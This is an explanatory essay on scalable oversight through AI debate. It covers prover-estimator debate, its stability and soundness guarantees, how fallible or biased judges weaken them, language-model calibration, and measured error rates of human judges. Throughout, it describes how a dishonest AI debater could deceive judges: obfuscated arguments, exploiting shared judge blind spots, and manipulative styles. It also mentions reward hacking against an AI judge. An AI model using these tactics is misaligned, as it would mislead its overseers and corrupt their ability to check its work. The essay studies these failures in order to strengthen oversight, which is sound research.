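In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem". Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it isn't, but the quick tests don't reveal its factors, and a widely used encryption system relies on how hard such factors are to find.

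The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has to pick a range at random, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten, and they repeat the process. After about 308 rounds they reach a single possible factor, which the judge checks by division. The chance that it is a factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so the judge finds nothing wrong and the dishonest debater wins.

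The honest debater can say there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct proof. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect factoring itself to defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why that argument is suspicious. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, who could build similar arguments for every physics question the team studied. One way to do this is to find a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, then argue that it is true and implies the answer. Repeating this produces many plausible claims, only a few of which are false, and the debater doesn't know which.

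Honest arguments in the same experiments were also long and fragile. One had about thirty subclaims with less than half the argument written out, and the largest disagreement over a final subclaim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument. For a large pull request, that means documenting why every piece of the code works. Prover-estimator debate still follows only one path through the argument, but changes what the opponent has to do.

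### The protocol round by round

The prover makes the claim and divides it into subclaims. The estimator only has to give the subclaims reasonable probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. It can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each of the prover's ten subclaims then has a 90% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know the factor either can't improve on those probabilities, so it can't gain an advantage.

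One example is the claim that most of twelve studies show that a drug works. The protocol has two settings: d, the number of rounds in which the prover divides a claim, and ρ, which limits how fragile an argument can be. Here d = 1 and ρ = 4.

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/16 here.
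3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then divides the claim into subclaims, one for each study.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. The protocol draws a set of true and false answers from those probabilities, and a fixed program works out whether the claim would follow. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The protocol multiplies the difference by 1/ρᵏ, where k is the number of dividing rounds left, counting the current one. Here that is 1/4.
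6. The prover chooses one subclaim. If any rounds are left, steps 3 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
7. For the last subclaim, the prover again says whether the probability is too low or too high. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so it can't adapt the evidence to the dispute. The human judge then answers yes or no, and the prover gains or loses the difference between that verdict (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability.

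The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In a plain-language summary of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge also decides in each round whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. In the formal version, the program decides this instead.

Suppose eight of the twelve studies support the drug and the prover is honest. The next table shows the prover's average reward for three ways the estimator could play.

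| What the estimator does | At the start | From the studies' probabilities | From the human verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Gives the claim 0% but tells the truth about every study | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Gives the claim 0% and says that two of the eight supporting studies, chosen at random, don't support it | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the estimator's story is consistent, since losing two studies leaves six out of twelve, which is no longer a majority. But the estimator now gives each supporting study only a 75% chance of being sound. The prover picks one, the judge confirms that it is sound, and the prover gains the missing 25 points, so the estimator does best by telling the truth.

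An estimator that lies early must either contradict itself later or keep lying until the human verdict. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that the penalty when the estimator is caught outweighs everything it gained before.

### What stability means

The penalty works only if a big lie about a claim requires fairly big lies about its subclaims. Let z be the correct answers to the q subclaims and M the program that works out the claim from them. Now replace z with answers z′ drawn at random, in any way that makes each one wrong with probability at most ε. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such way of drawing,

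P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

ρ describes the worst case, in which the errors are coordinated to do as much damage as possible. For the twelve studies, the most damaging errors overturn two of the eight that support the drug, chosen at random. Each of the eight is then wrong a quarter of the time and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the same figure for any large literature in which two-thirds of the studies support a drug.

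Now suppose that a claim needs all q of its subclaims, as a theorem needs every step of its proof. Making one randomly chosen subclaim false overturns the conclusion every time, but each subclaim is false only 1/q of the time, so ρ equals q. With a hundred steps, an estimator can give the theorem probability zero while being only one percentage point off on each step.

The July 2026 version of the paper introduced this definition to correct an error in the 2025 theorem. In their summary of the earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should lead to about 95% confidence in the claim. Beth Barnes, commenting on the summary, took the condition to mean that a claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which would exclude every argument in which errors accumulate. Under the new definition,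 errors may grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, and the rewards shrink to match.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for honest provers is called completeness. If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ per debate, whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, this minimum is 1/4⁶, or 1/4096.

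Soundness is the guarantee against lying. For every strategy the prover might use, the estimator has a strategy that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

(share of the prover's answers that are correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small number that more computing power for the estimator can reduce. A prover that always lies earns at most η. This holds even if its arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Together the two guarantees make honesty the prover's best policy, provided that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator has adapted to the prover.

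Stability also makes training faster. If each claim has twelve subclaims, five rounds produce about 249,000 final subclaims. In a simple recursive debate where only one of them is wrong, an opponent searching at random would need about that many debates to find it. With ρ = 4, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, which is 1,024 for five rounds.

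The compute the estimator needs grows much faster than this suggests. In the proof, it is proportional to 2³�q/η², and η must be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ to be useful.

With twelve subclaims the exponent is 3 × 12, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. This is an upper limit, and a trained model may need far less. Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence tend to be more stable, but each extra piece multiplies the limit by eight.

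Soundness also assumes that the estimator has access to all of the prover's knowledge. A commenter on the 2025 summary asked what happens if the prover can locate a flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

### When the judge is wrong

Like other proofs about debate, this one treats the judge's answers as the truth, so it sets no limit on how often the judge can be wrong. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, extends the proof to a judge whose answer to the last question is wrong with probability e.

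In the one-round debate about the drug, an honest prover picks a study that supports the drug, and a truthful estimator gives it 100%. The prover in the proof always points towards the truth, so it says "too low". It loses nothing if the judge is right, but loses 1 if the judge wrongly rejects the study. Its average reward is therefore 1/16 − e, where e is how often the judge makes that error. An error rate of 1% reduces the reward from 0.0625 to 0.0525, and a rate of 6.25% reduces it to zero.

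For more rounds, let εₖ be the estimator's largest error about the subclaims in round k, and εd₊₁ its error about the original claim. The rounds count down from d to 1. Compared with telling the truth, the most that the estimator can gain by lying is

- εd₊₁/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start,
- (ρεₖ − εₖ₊₁)/ρᵏ in each round k, and
- −ε₁ at the human verdict.

Almost everything cancels, leaving −εd₊₁ × (1/ρᵈ − 1/ρᵈ⁺¹), which is never positive, so lying doesn't pay. (The paper prints the last item as ε₀ with a plus sign. It has to be −ε₁ for the sum to work, because the judge checks a subclaim from round 1. The paper's result is still correct.) A fallible judge changes the last item to at most e − ε₁, so the honest prover can be sure of only

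1/ρᵈ⁺¹ − e

The guarantee is worthless unless e is below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

| Argument | ρ | Rounds | The judge's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of twelve subclaims support each claim | 4 | 1 | 1 in 16 |
| The same | 4 | 5 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Each claim needs all twelve subclaims | 12 | 1 | 1 in 144 |
| The same | 12 | 5 | 1 in 3 million |
| A million steps, all needed, halved each round | 2 | 20 | 1 in 2.1 million |

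For arguments that need every step, the limit is close to one error in the total number of steps, about the same as if a person checked them all. Debate saves the judge most of the work here, but the judge still has to be as reliable. The limit is much looser for stable arguments. With five rounds of twelve subclaims, it is about sixty times looser than one error in all 249,000 final subclaims.

Following an error upwards also shows the limit. If the judge is wrong about a final subclaim with probability e, an estimator can be off by e without penalty. Stability allows an error of up to ρe one level higher, then ρ²e, and finally ρᵈe for the original claim. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an error rate of 1 in 1,024 could make a true claim look certainly false. This limit is slightly looser than 1 in 4,096 because it assumes that the prover has also learned to predict the judge's mistakes.

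An error rate just under the limit only keeps honesty worthwhile for the prover. Ensuring that nearly all the prover's answers are correct takes a much more reliable judge, because an honest prover can lose e and a lying one can gain e. Including both effects in the paper's equilibrium proof raises the upper bound on the share of wrong answers by 2eρᵈ⁺¹. To keep this increase below one percentage point with ρ = 4 and five rounds, the judge can be wrong at most once in about 820,000 answers. The proof needs this reliability to rule out the worst case, but training might go well with a less reliable judge.

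In Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified version, people also check the estimator's consistency, so the calculation would include more human answers. A mistake in round k would matter only 1/ρᵏ as much as a mistake at the end, so the judge could be fairly careless about the broad structure of an argument but not about its final details.

### Random slips and shared mistakes

If the judge's mistakes are random, a majority vote of several judges can meet these limits. When each judge errs independently one time in ten, a vote of thirteen judges is enough for the limit of 1 in 4,096, and a vote of twenty-three is enough for 1 in 820,000.

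The estimator can also learn to expect random slips. Suppose judges misread 1% of final questions. The estimator then loses least by giving a true subclaim 99%, since that is how often the judges will accept it, and the prover neither gains nor loses on average at the last step. The estimator's probabilities for larger claims have to be consistent with the 99%, but this hardly matters for a stable argument. If judges slip independently on 1% of the twelve studies, the majority comes out wrong only 0.26% of the time. If the next level has the same structure, the error there is about 0.02%. In an argument that needs all twelve subclaims, the 1% error grows to 11% after one level and 76% after two.

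The factor ρ is therefore an upper bound, which errors reach only if they coincide in the most damaging way. Independent errors rarely coincide like this, but errors that judges share can.

Suppose only six of the twelve studies really support the drug, and a seventh seems to but has a statistical flaw that judges never notice. An estimator that knows about the flaw gives the seventh study 0%. The prover says "too low", the judge accepts the study, and the prover gains 1. In a five-round debate, that is 4,096 times what an honest prover is sure of earning. The estimator soon learns to give the study 100%. It must then give 100% to the false claim that most studies support the drug, or lose for being inconsistent. Both systems have been rewarded for agreeing with the judges' mistake, and neither the rewards nor the probabilities would reveal it.

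Stability helps if the evidence favors the truth by a large enough margin. If eight studies support the drug and judges wrongly reject one, the majority still supports it. But the theorem requires stability only for the honest prover's argument, so a dishonest prover can look for claims where a single blind spot in the judges would change the outcome.

Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in the comments on the 2025 summary. Suppose people tend to think that anything negative is improbable. The estimator could try to predict their answers, but biased answers needn't be consistent with one another. The prover could then catch the estimator either for disagreeing with people or for contradicting itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. If the same people would get the wrong answer by checking every branch of an argument, then debate, which approximates that check faster,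 can't be expected to give the right one. He was particularly worried about using debate for safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a rule that lets a debater overwrite a small fraction of the judges' answers. This might help, but Irving wasn't confident that it would work with debaters of limited computing power. Buhl and colleagues list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements, and the calculation above supports that separation. Stability means that small errors in the estimator's probabilities for subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. But stability doesn't protect against errors in the human verdict, which carries the largest reward in the debate and isn't corrected by any later step.

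### Correct arguments that lose

An honest prover can also lose because its argument is too fragile. Suppose it has a correct proof with a hundred necessary steps, in a one-round debate with ρ set to 4. The estimator can give the theorem a probability of 0% and each step 99%, which is consistent if exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The prover's only reward is then 0.01 from the human verdict, less than a sixth of the 1/16 that a stable argument would have earned. With five rounds of a hundred subclaims, its reward could fall to one ten-billionth.

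The estimator would give the same answers to an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw. The protocol protects people from the flawed argument by giving up its guarantee for the sound proof. Setting ρ to 100 would restore that guarantee, but the judge would then have to be wrong less than once in 10,000 answers, even in a one-round debate.

Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post. In her view, the problem was always telling sound but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, suggested that the result should still change the minds of people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only usefulness. I think Barnes is right that the hardest part remains, because nobody yet knows how many important claims have stable arguments. Still,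 it is much better for a method to fail by rejecting good arguments than by accepting bad ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most fragile arguments are mathematical. Debaters could write those parts as proofs that a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For other claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make a fragile argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. But then safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, an argument based on twelve studies that share a faulty measuring method would look very stable.

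### Language models as estimators

The estimator will be a language model, so its own probabilities near zero and one matter too. An error does no harm unless the prover can predict its direction, but the rewards are so small that even a slight predictable error can outweigh them. If an estimator always rounds 99.6% up to 100% and the prover detects this, the prover gains 0.004 at the last step, about sixteen times the honest reward of 1/4096. To guarantee that at least 95% of answers are correct with ρ = 4 and five rounds, the proof keeps the prover's ability to exploit such errors below about one part in 4.5 million.

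Ordinary language models make far larger errors than this when asked how confident they are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they estimated a 34% chance of being right but were right less than 10% of the time.

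Newer models vary a great deal in how often they are right when they are at least 90% confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* measured this for AI agents on questions they had to research, and *EarthRecord* measured it on changes in land use seen in satellite images.

| Model | Test | Answers given at 90% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) | 123 | 82.9% |
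| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 97 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *EarthRecord* (2026) | 89.1% of runs | 84.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 45.4% of runs | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 1.9% of runs | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in its 123 answers was 98.5%, so it should have made about two errors, but it made 21. Fable 5's average confidence was 94.5%, almost exactly its accuracy. Opus 5.5 was never wrong when its confidence was 90% or above, but it was that confident too rarely for us to infer much about its reliability at 99.9%.

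Models also tend to state probabilities coarsely. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 close to calibrated overall, but it asked for whole percentages, so no model could give an answer between 99% and 100%.

Judging a long argument may be harder for models than answering questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model picked 87 open problems in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of solving each. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. It tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved. But it repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof, which is the kind of mistake an estimator would have to catch.

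Instead of relying on a model's stated confidence, a developer could sample several answers or read the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that such internal probabilities, after rescaling, were off by 3 to 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 27 for stated confidence. Correcting the stated figures using questions with known answers reduced their average error to between 0.5 and 3.2 points. Half a point is still about twenty times 1/4096, and because it is an average over the whole scale, it gives little information about errors near zero or one.

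Training against a prover should teach an estimator to avoid the errors that a prover can exploit, so these figures are only a starting point. The one attempt so far had discouraging results. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages, with larger models as judges. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its calibration didn't reliably improve, and its probabilities in a sample debate were all close to 50%. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

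Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn. But their models were far less capable than current ones and struggled to divide a claim sensibly at all, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Results with other forms of debate are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with an AI judge that was far from perfect. A single model trained on the judge's scores kept scoring higher, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. When two models debated, accuracy rose along with the scores.

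## Measuring and reducing the error rates of human judges

Proofs about debate assume the judge's answers are correct, so only experiments can show how often real judges are wrong. In one example of prover-estimator debate, honesty was guaranteed to be the better strategy only if the judge erred less than once in 4,096 answers. Researchers can test people against such a standard by giving them questions with known answers and counting the mistakes, but the test must be very long to show that mistakes are that rare, and its questions must resemble the ones on which debates will end.

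### How long a test has to be

A judge whose true error rate is p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of answering n questions without a mistake. Statisticians usually treat an error rate as ruled out if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred flawless answers therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, but not lower ones.

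| Error rate to rule out | Flawless answers needed | Working time at five minutes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 4,096 | 12,300 | About 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The last row would take about 125 years of full-time work. All these figures are minimums, because a single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take 4,700 answers. A judge also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. Someone who errs once in 2,000 answers on average has only a 22% chance of getting 3,000 right in a row.

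The rule assumes that the answers are independent. If a hundred people answer the same thirty questions, they produce 3,000 answers, but the sample for estimating how many questions fool everyone is only thirty. Even if none of the thirty fools anyone, nearly one in ten similar questions could still fool everyone.

### People who check things for a living

Forensic examiners have a task similar to a judge's at the end of a debate. For example, they compare two fingerprints and decide whether the same finger made both. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people sometimes claimed a "zero error rate" for fingerprint identification in the past. Several large tests have since measured examiners' errors.

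*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) follows up a test of 169 examiners that the same group published in 2011. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 volunteers decided whether the same gun had fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a similar test of palm prints with 226 examiners.

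| Task | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Palm prints | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Fingerprint examiners did far better than people who claimed certainty about trivia. Their rate of false matches was close to one in a thousand, but this was partly because they were cautious, and they missed true matches far more often. A debate judge can't rely on the same caution, because wrongly rejecting a true claim also rewards the wrong debater.

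These figures also have limited precision. Monson and colleagues collected 8,640 comparisons, but their 95% interval for the rate of false matches between bullets runs from 0.3% to 1.4%. The examiners were also volunteers, who may have been more careful or skilled than other examiners.

Measured error rates depend on how researchers count inconclusive decisions. In one study, handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different people and wrongly concluded 114 times (3.1%) that one person had written them. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that 547 of those decisions were inconclusive, and that leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that they hadn't counted inconclusive decisions as correct either, and that they had reported the rate both ways.

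For debate, the relevant error rate depends on whether judges may decline to answer. If they may, it is 3.6%. If they must answer, and would have guessed at random in the 547 unclear cases, it would be about 10%, even without counting wrong answers that the examiners had called only probable.

Engineers who study the safety of industrial plants use standard error rates for typical tasks. In HEART, a method from the 1980s, the rate is about one error in 2,500 when a skilled and motivated person does a completely familiar task with time to correct mistakes. It is one in 50 for a routine task done quickly, and about one in six for a complex task that requires a high level of understanding. Analysts then raise these rates for conditions such as time pressure. The rates are meant for planning and are not counts of judges' mistakes, but they suggest that a limit of one error in 4,096 is hard to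 meet even in routine work.

Finding an error is harder than checking one that somebody has pointed out. In a 1978 experiment by Glenford Myers, 59 experienced programmers tested a short program and found, on average, about a third of its known errors. In a debate, an honest debater looks for errors on the judge's behalf, so debate should catch more of them than ordinary code review does, as long as the judge recognises an error once it is pointed out.

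### Debates with human judges

Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate about science-fiction stories. Judges were right in 84% of the debates, but wrong in 12% of the verdicts they were at least 95% sure of. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with language models as the debaters. Its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

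In both experiments the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge, so an honest debater could win by quoting a decisive passage. Judges did worse in later experiments, which asked other kinds of questions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims about Covid were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. AI debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded about half of the judges who had started out right.

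The judges were overconfident after debates, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score was 0.231, barely better than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to every claim, so their probabilities had little value. Debate still reduced overconfidence compared with hearing a single adviser, after which the score was 0.335.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants, who considered little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate on the exact question they had to answer.

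Carro and colleagues also checked whether judges were more reliable when they were more confident. Across two of their experimental groups, judges were wrong 39% of the time overall and 25% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 did not necessarily mean an 85% chance of being right. Judges gave well under 150 verdicts with that much confidence, so the 25% is a rough figure, but it is hard to reconcile with an error rate anywhere near one in a hundred.

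Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could sway a judge. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches in a more manipulative style, sometimes choosing the side that accused the true culprit and sometimes the other. Among 369 judges, rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

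Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a style picked at random would probably have less effect. But training selects styles in much the same way, since debaters repeat whatever wins. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use these styles, so their results don't show whether debaters would learn them unprompted.

Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. They may be right, but each story used only one order, so the gap could also be due to two of the four stories being harder than the other two.

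These accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other, because the questions differed too much in difficulty and in what judges already believed. The judges also weighed whole arguments, whereas the proofs only require a judge to answer one narrow question at the end of a recursive debate. The error rates of 12% and 25% among confident verdicts are probably higher than they would be for a narrow check, such as looking up a version number. Forensic tests are closer to a narrow check, but nobody was trying to mislead those examiners.

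### Correcting stated confidence

People who gave odds of 1,000:1 in the 1977 experiments were right 81% to 88% of the time. Someone relying on their answers can use odds of about 4:1 to 7:1 instead. This correction is the best supported because it rests on observed accuracy, but it requires a record of similar questions. It can also fail if debaters learn to make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

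The size of the record also limits how extreme the corrected probability can be. Suppose a judge has given fifty answers with certainty and all were right. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand, estimates the chance that the next answer is wrong as (errors + 1) / (answers + 2), or 1 in 52 here. The estimate falls to 1 in 1,000 only after 998 answers without an error, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is then still about 1 in 330.

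Capping the probabilities people may state requires no record of their past accuracy. Suppose the cap is 99% and a logarithmic rule scores the answers. Someone who says 99.9999% but is right 90% of the time loses an average of 1.38 points per answer without the cap and 0.47 with it. Someone who really is right 99.9999% of the time loses an average of only 0.01 points per answer by saying 99%.

For single judgments, capping the stated probability limits the damage from overconfidence and sacrifices little accuracy. A cap works badly for long arguments, because an argument with a thousand steps, each capped at 99%, would seem almost certain to contain a mistake, however sound the steps were. The cap should also be looser for people with a proven record, since rounding away extreme forecasts reduced superforecasters' accuracy far more than that of other tournament participants.

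Evidence for comparisons with known risks is weaker. The public's estimates of human extinction were far lower when people were given examples of such risks along with a new answer format, but nobody can say which estimates were more accurate. A judge could usefully compare a probability with the error rate on similar checks, but even professionals may not know that rate. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners by Murrie and colleagues. The examiners' estimates of how often false matches occur in work such as fingerprint comparison ranged from "impossible" to one in two, and 79% could give no source for their figure.

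These corrections matter when a protocol uses confidence to weight votes or to decide which questions need another look, but they don't change any yes-or-no verdict. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, keeping only the verdicts with confidence of 85 or more would have cut the error rate from 39% to 25%, but it would have discarded 72% of the verdicts. Discarding uncertain verdicts in a debate would also give a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge.

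### Having several judges vote

Voting can change the verdict itself. In the next table, each judge independently has a 5% chance of error. The last column adds misleading questions, which make up 1% of the total and which each judge gets wrong 95% of the time.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong if 1% of questions mislead nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.9% |
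| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

Going from one judge to five removes most of the errors in both cases. After that, extra judges help only if no questions mislead everyone. If trained debaters steered 20% of debates to end on misleading questions, the majority would be wrong about 20% of the time, however many judges voted.

False matches, the worst mistakes fingerprint examiners make, seem to be mostly of the kind that a second opinion catches. Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had seen about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. They repeated none of their four false matches but 30% of their missed matches. Four is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that missed matches are the more systematic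 error.

Results from debates are less clear. Carro and colleagues report that the accuracy of groups deciding by majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of the gain came from reading the debate, since individual judges in the same pool were right about 61% of the time afterwards. Three judges with 61% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 66% by majority vote, but the experiment was too small to show whether voting produced that improvement.

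Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate. One experiment with short conversations is too little evidence to give up on discussion, but separate votes take less time and keep a confident person from swaying the others.

Shared errors are a worse problem when AI systems stand in for human judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of AI jurors based on the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one test, where 1 means that they always err together. Predictions of these juries' accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Juries that mixed families of models also did worse than independence would predict.

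### Choosing and helping judges

A limited number of examiners made most of the errors in the firearms test, so picking better judges could lower the error rate. But better judges are hard to identify, because each examiner made about fifty comparisons, and a perfect score on fifty rules out only error rates above about 6%. Identifying a judge who errs once in a thousand answers would require giving that person thousands of test questions. Researchers can more realistically remove the worst judges and then measure the error rate of the rest.

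Judges might also do better if they knew what to look at. In the detective study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive. This doesn't prove that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help, because the people who cited it may have been better at the task or had easier stories. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges consider the evidence and the replies to it before deciding.

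Letting judges ask questions can remove some errors that judges share. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge sided with the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. A larger panel might not have fixed the misunderstanding, since other lay readers of the same transcript could easily have shared it.

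### What the UK AI Security Institute asks of psychologists

UK AISI's research agenda includes cognitive science questions about how to measure and reduce human judges' error rates. One is whether judges do better with more time to reflect, though they would then produce fewer judgments to train on. Others are which questions judges should ask an AI system, and whether they ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it too readily.

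The agenda calls for trials in which people play the parts of the AI systems. Researchers could have human provers and estimators try prover-estimator debate. They could also change the inputs to a protocol slightly and see whether the outcome changes, which would begin to test the stability that the theory assumes. UK AISI also wants a new test of cross-examination, which in earlier experiments stopped debaters from winning through ambiguous language.

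Part of the agenda concerns people who audit AI systems for sabotage. Nearly everything they see will be harmless, and people tend to become less attentive when there is almost never anything to find. Debate judges could face the same problem if training works and most debaters become honest. A test in which half the answers are false might then underestimate their error rate.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. Some of the five, such as conflicts between people's values, aren't problems of error rates, because there may be no agreed answer to count mistakes against.

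### Testing judges on the questions debaters produce

The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues hadn't trained against human judges, and they argued for positions the researchers had assigned. Irving and Askell warned in 2019 that such tests can mislead, since honest debaters may beat unpractised liars but lose to practised ones. A better experiment would take its questions from trained debaters.

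1. Researchers choose a field in which a computer can check the answers, such as formal proofs or programs with known behaviour. The answer key has to be far more reliable than the judges, or its own mistakes will hide theirs.
2. They train AI debaters under the protocol until the debaters' strategies settle. In half of the debates, one side has to defend a claim that the researchers know is false.
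3. They draw 3,000 questions at random from those on which the debates end, and mix in 3,000 ordinary questions from the same field.
4. They plant errors in additional questions by altering correct steps and confirming by computer that the results are false. In some batches half of the steps are false, and in others only one in a hundred.
5. Five judges answer each question separately, with the time and tools they would have in real use. They give a verdict and the odds that they are right, and answer some of the questions again a month later.

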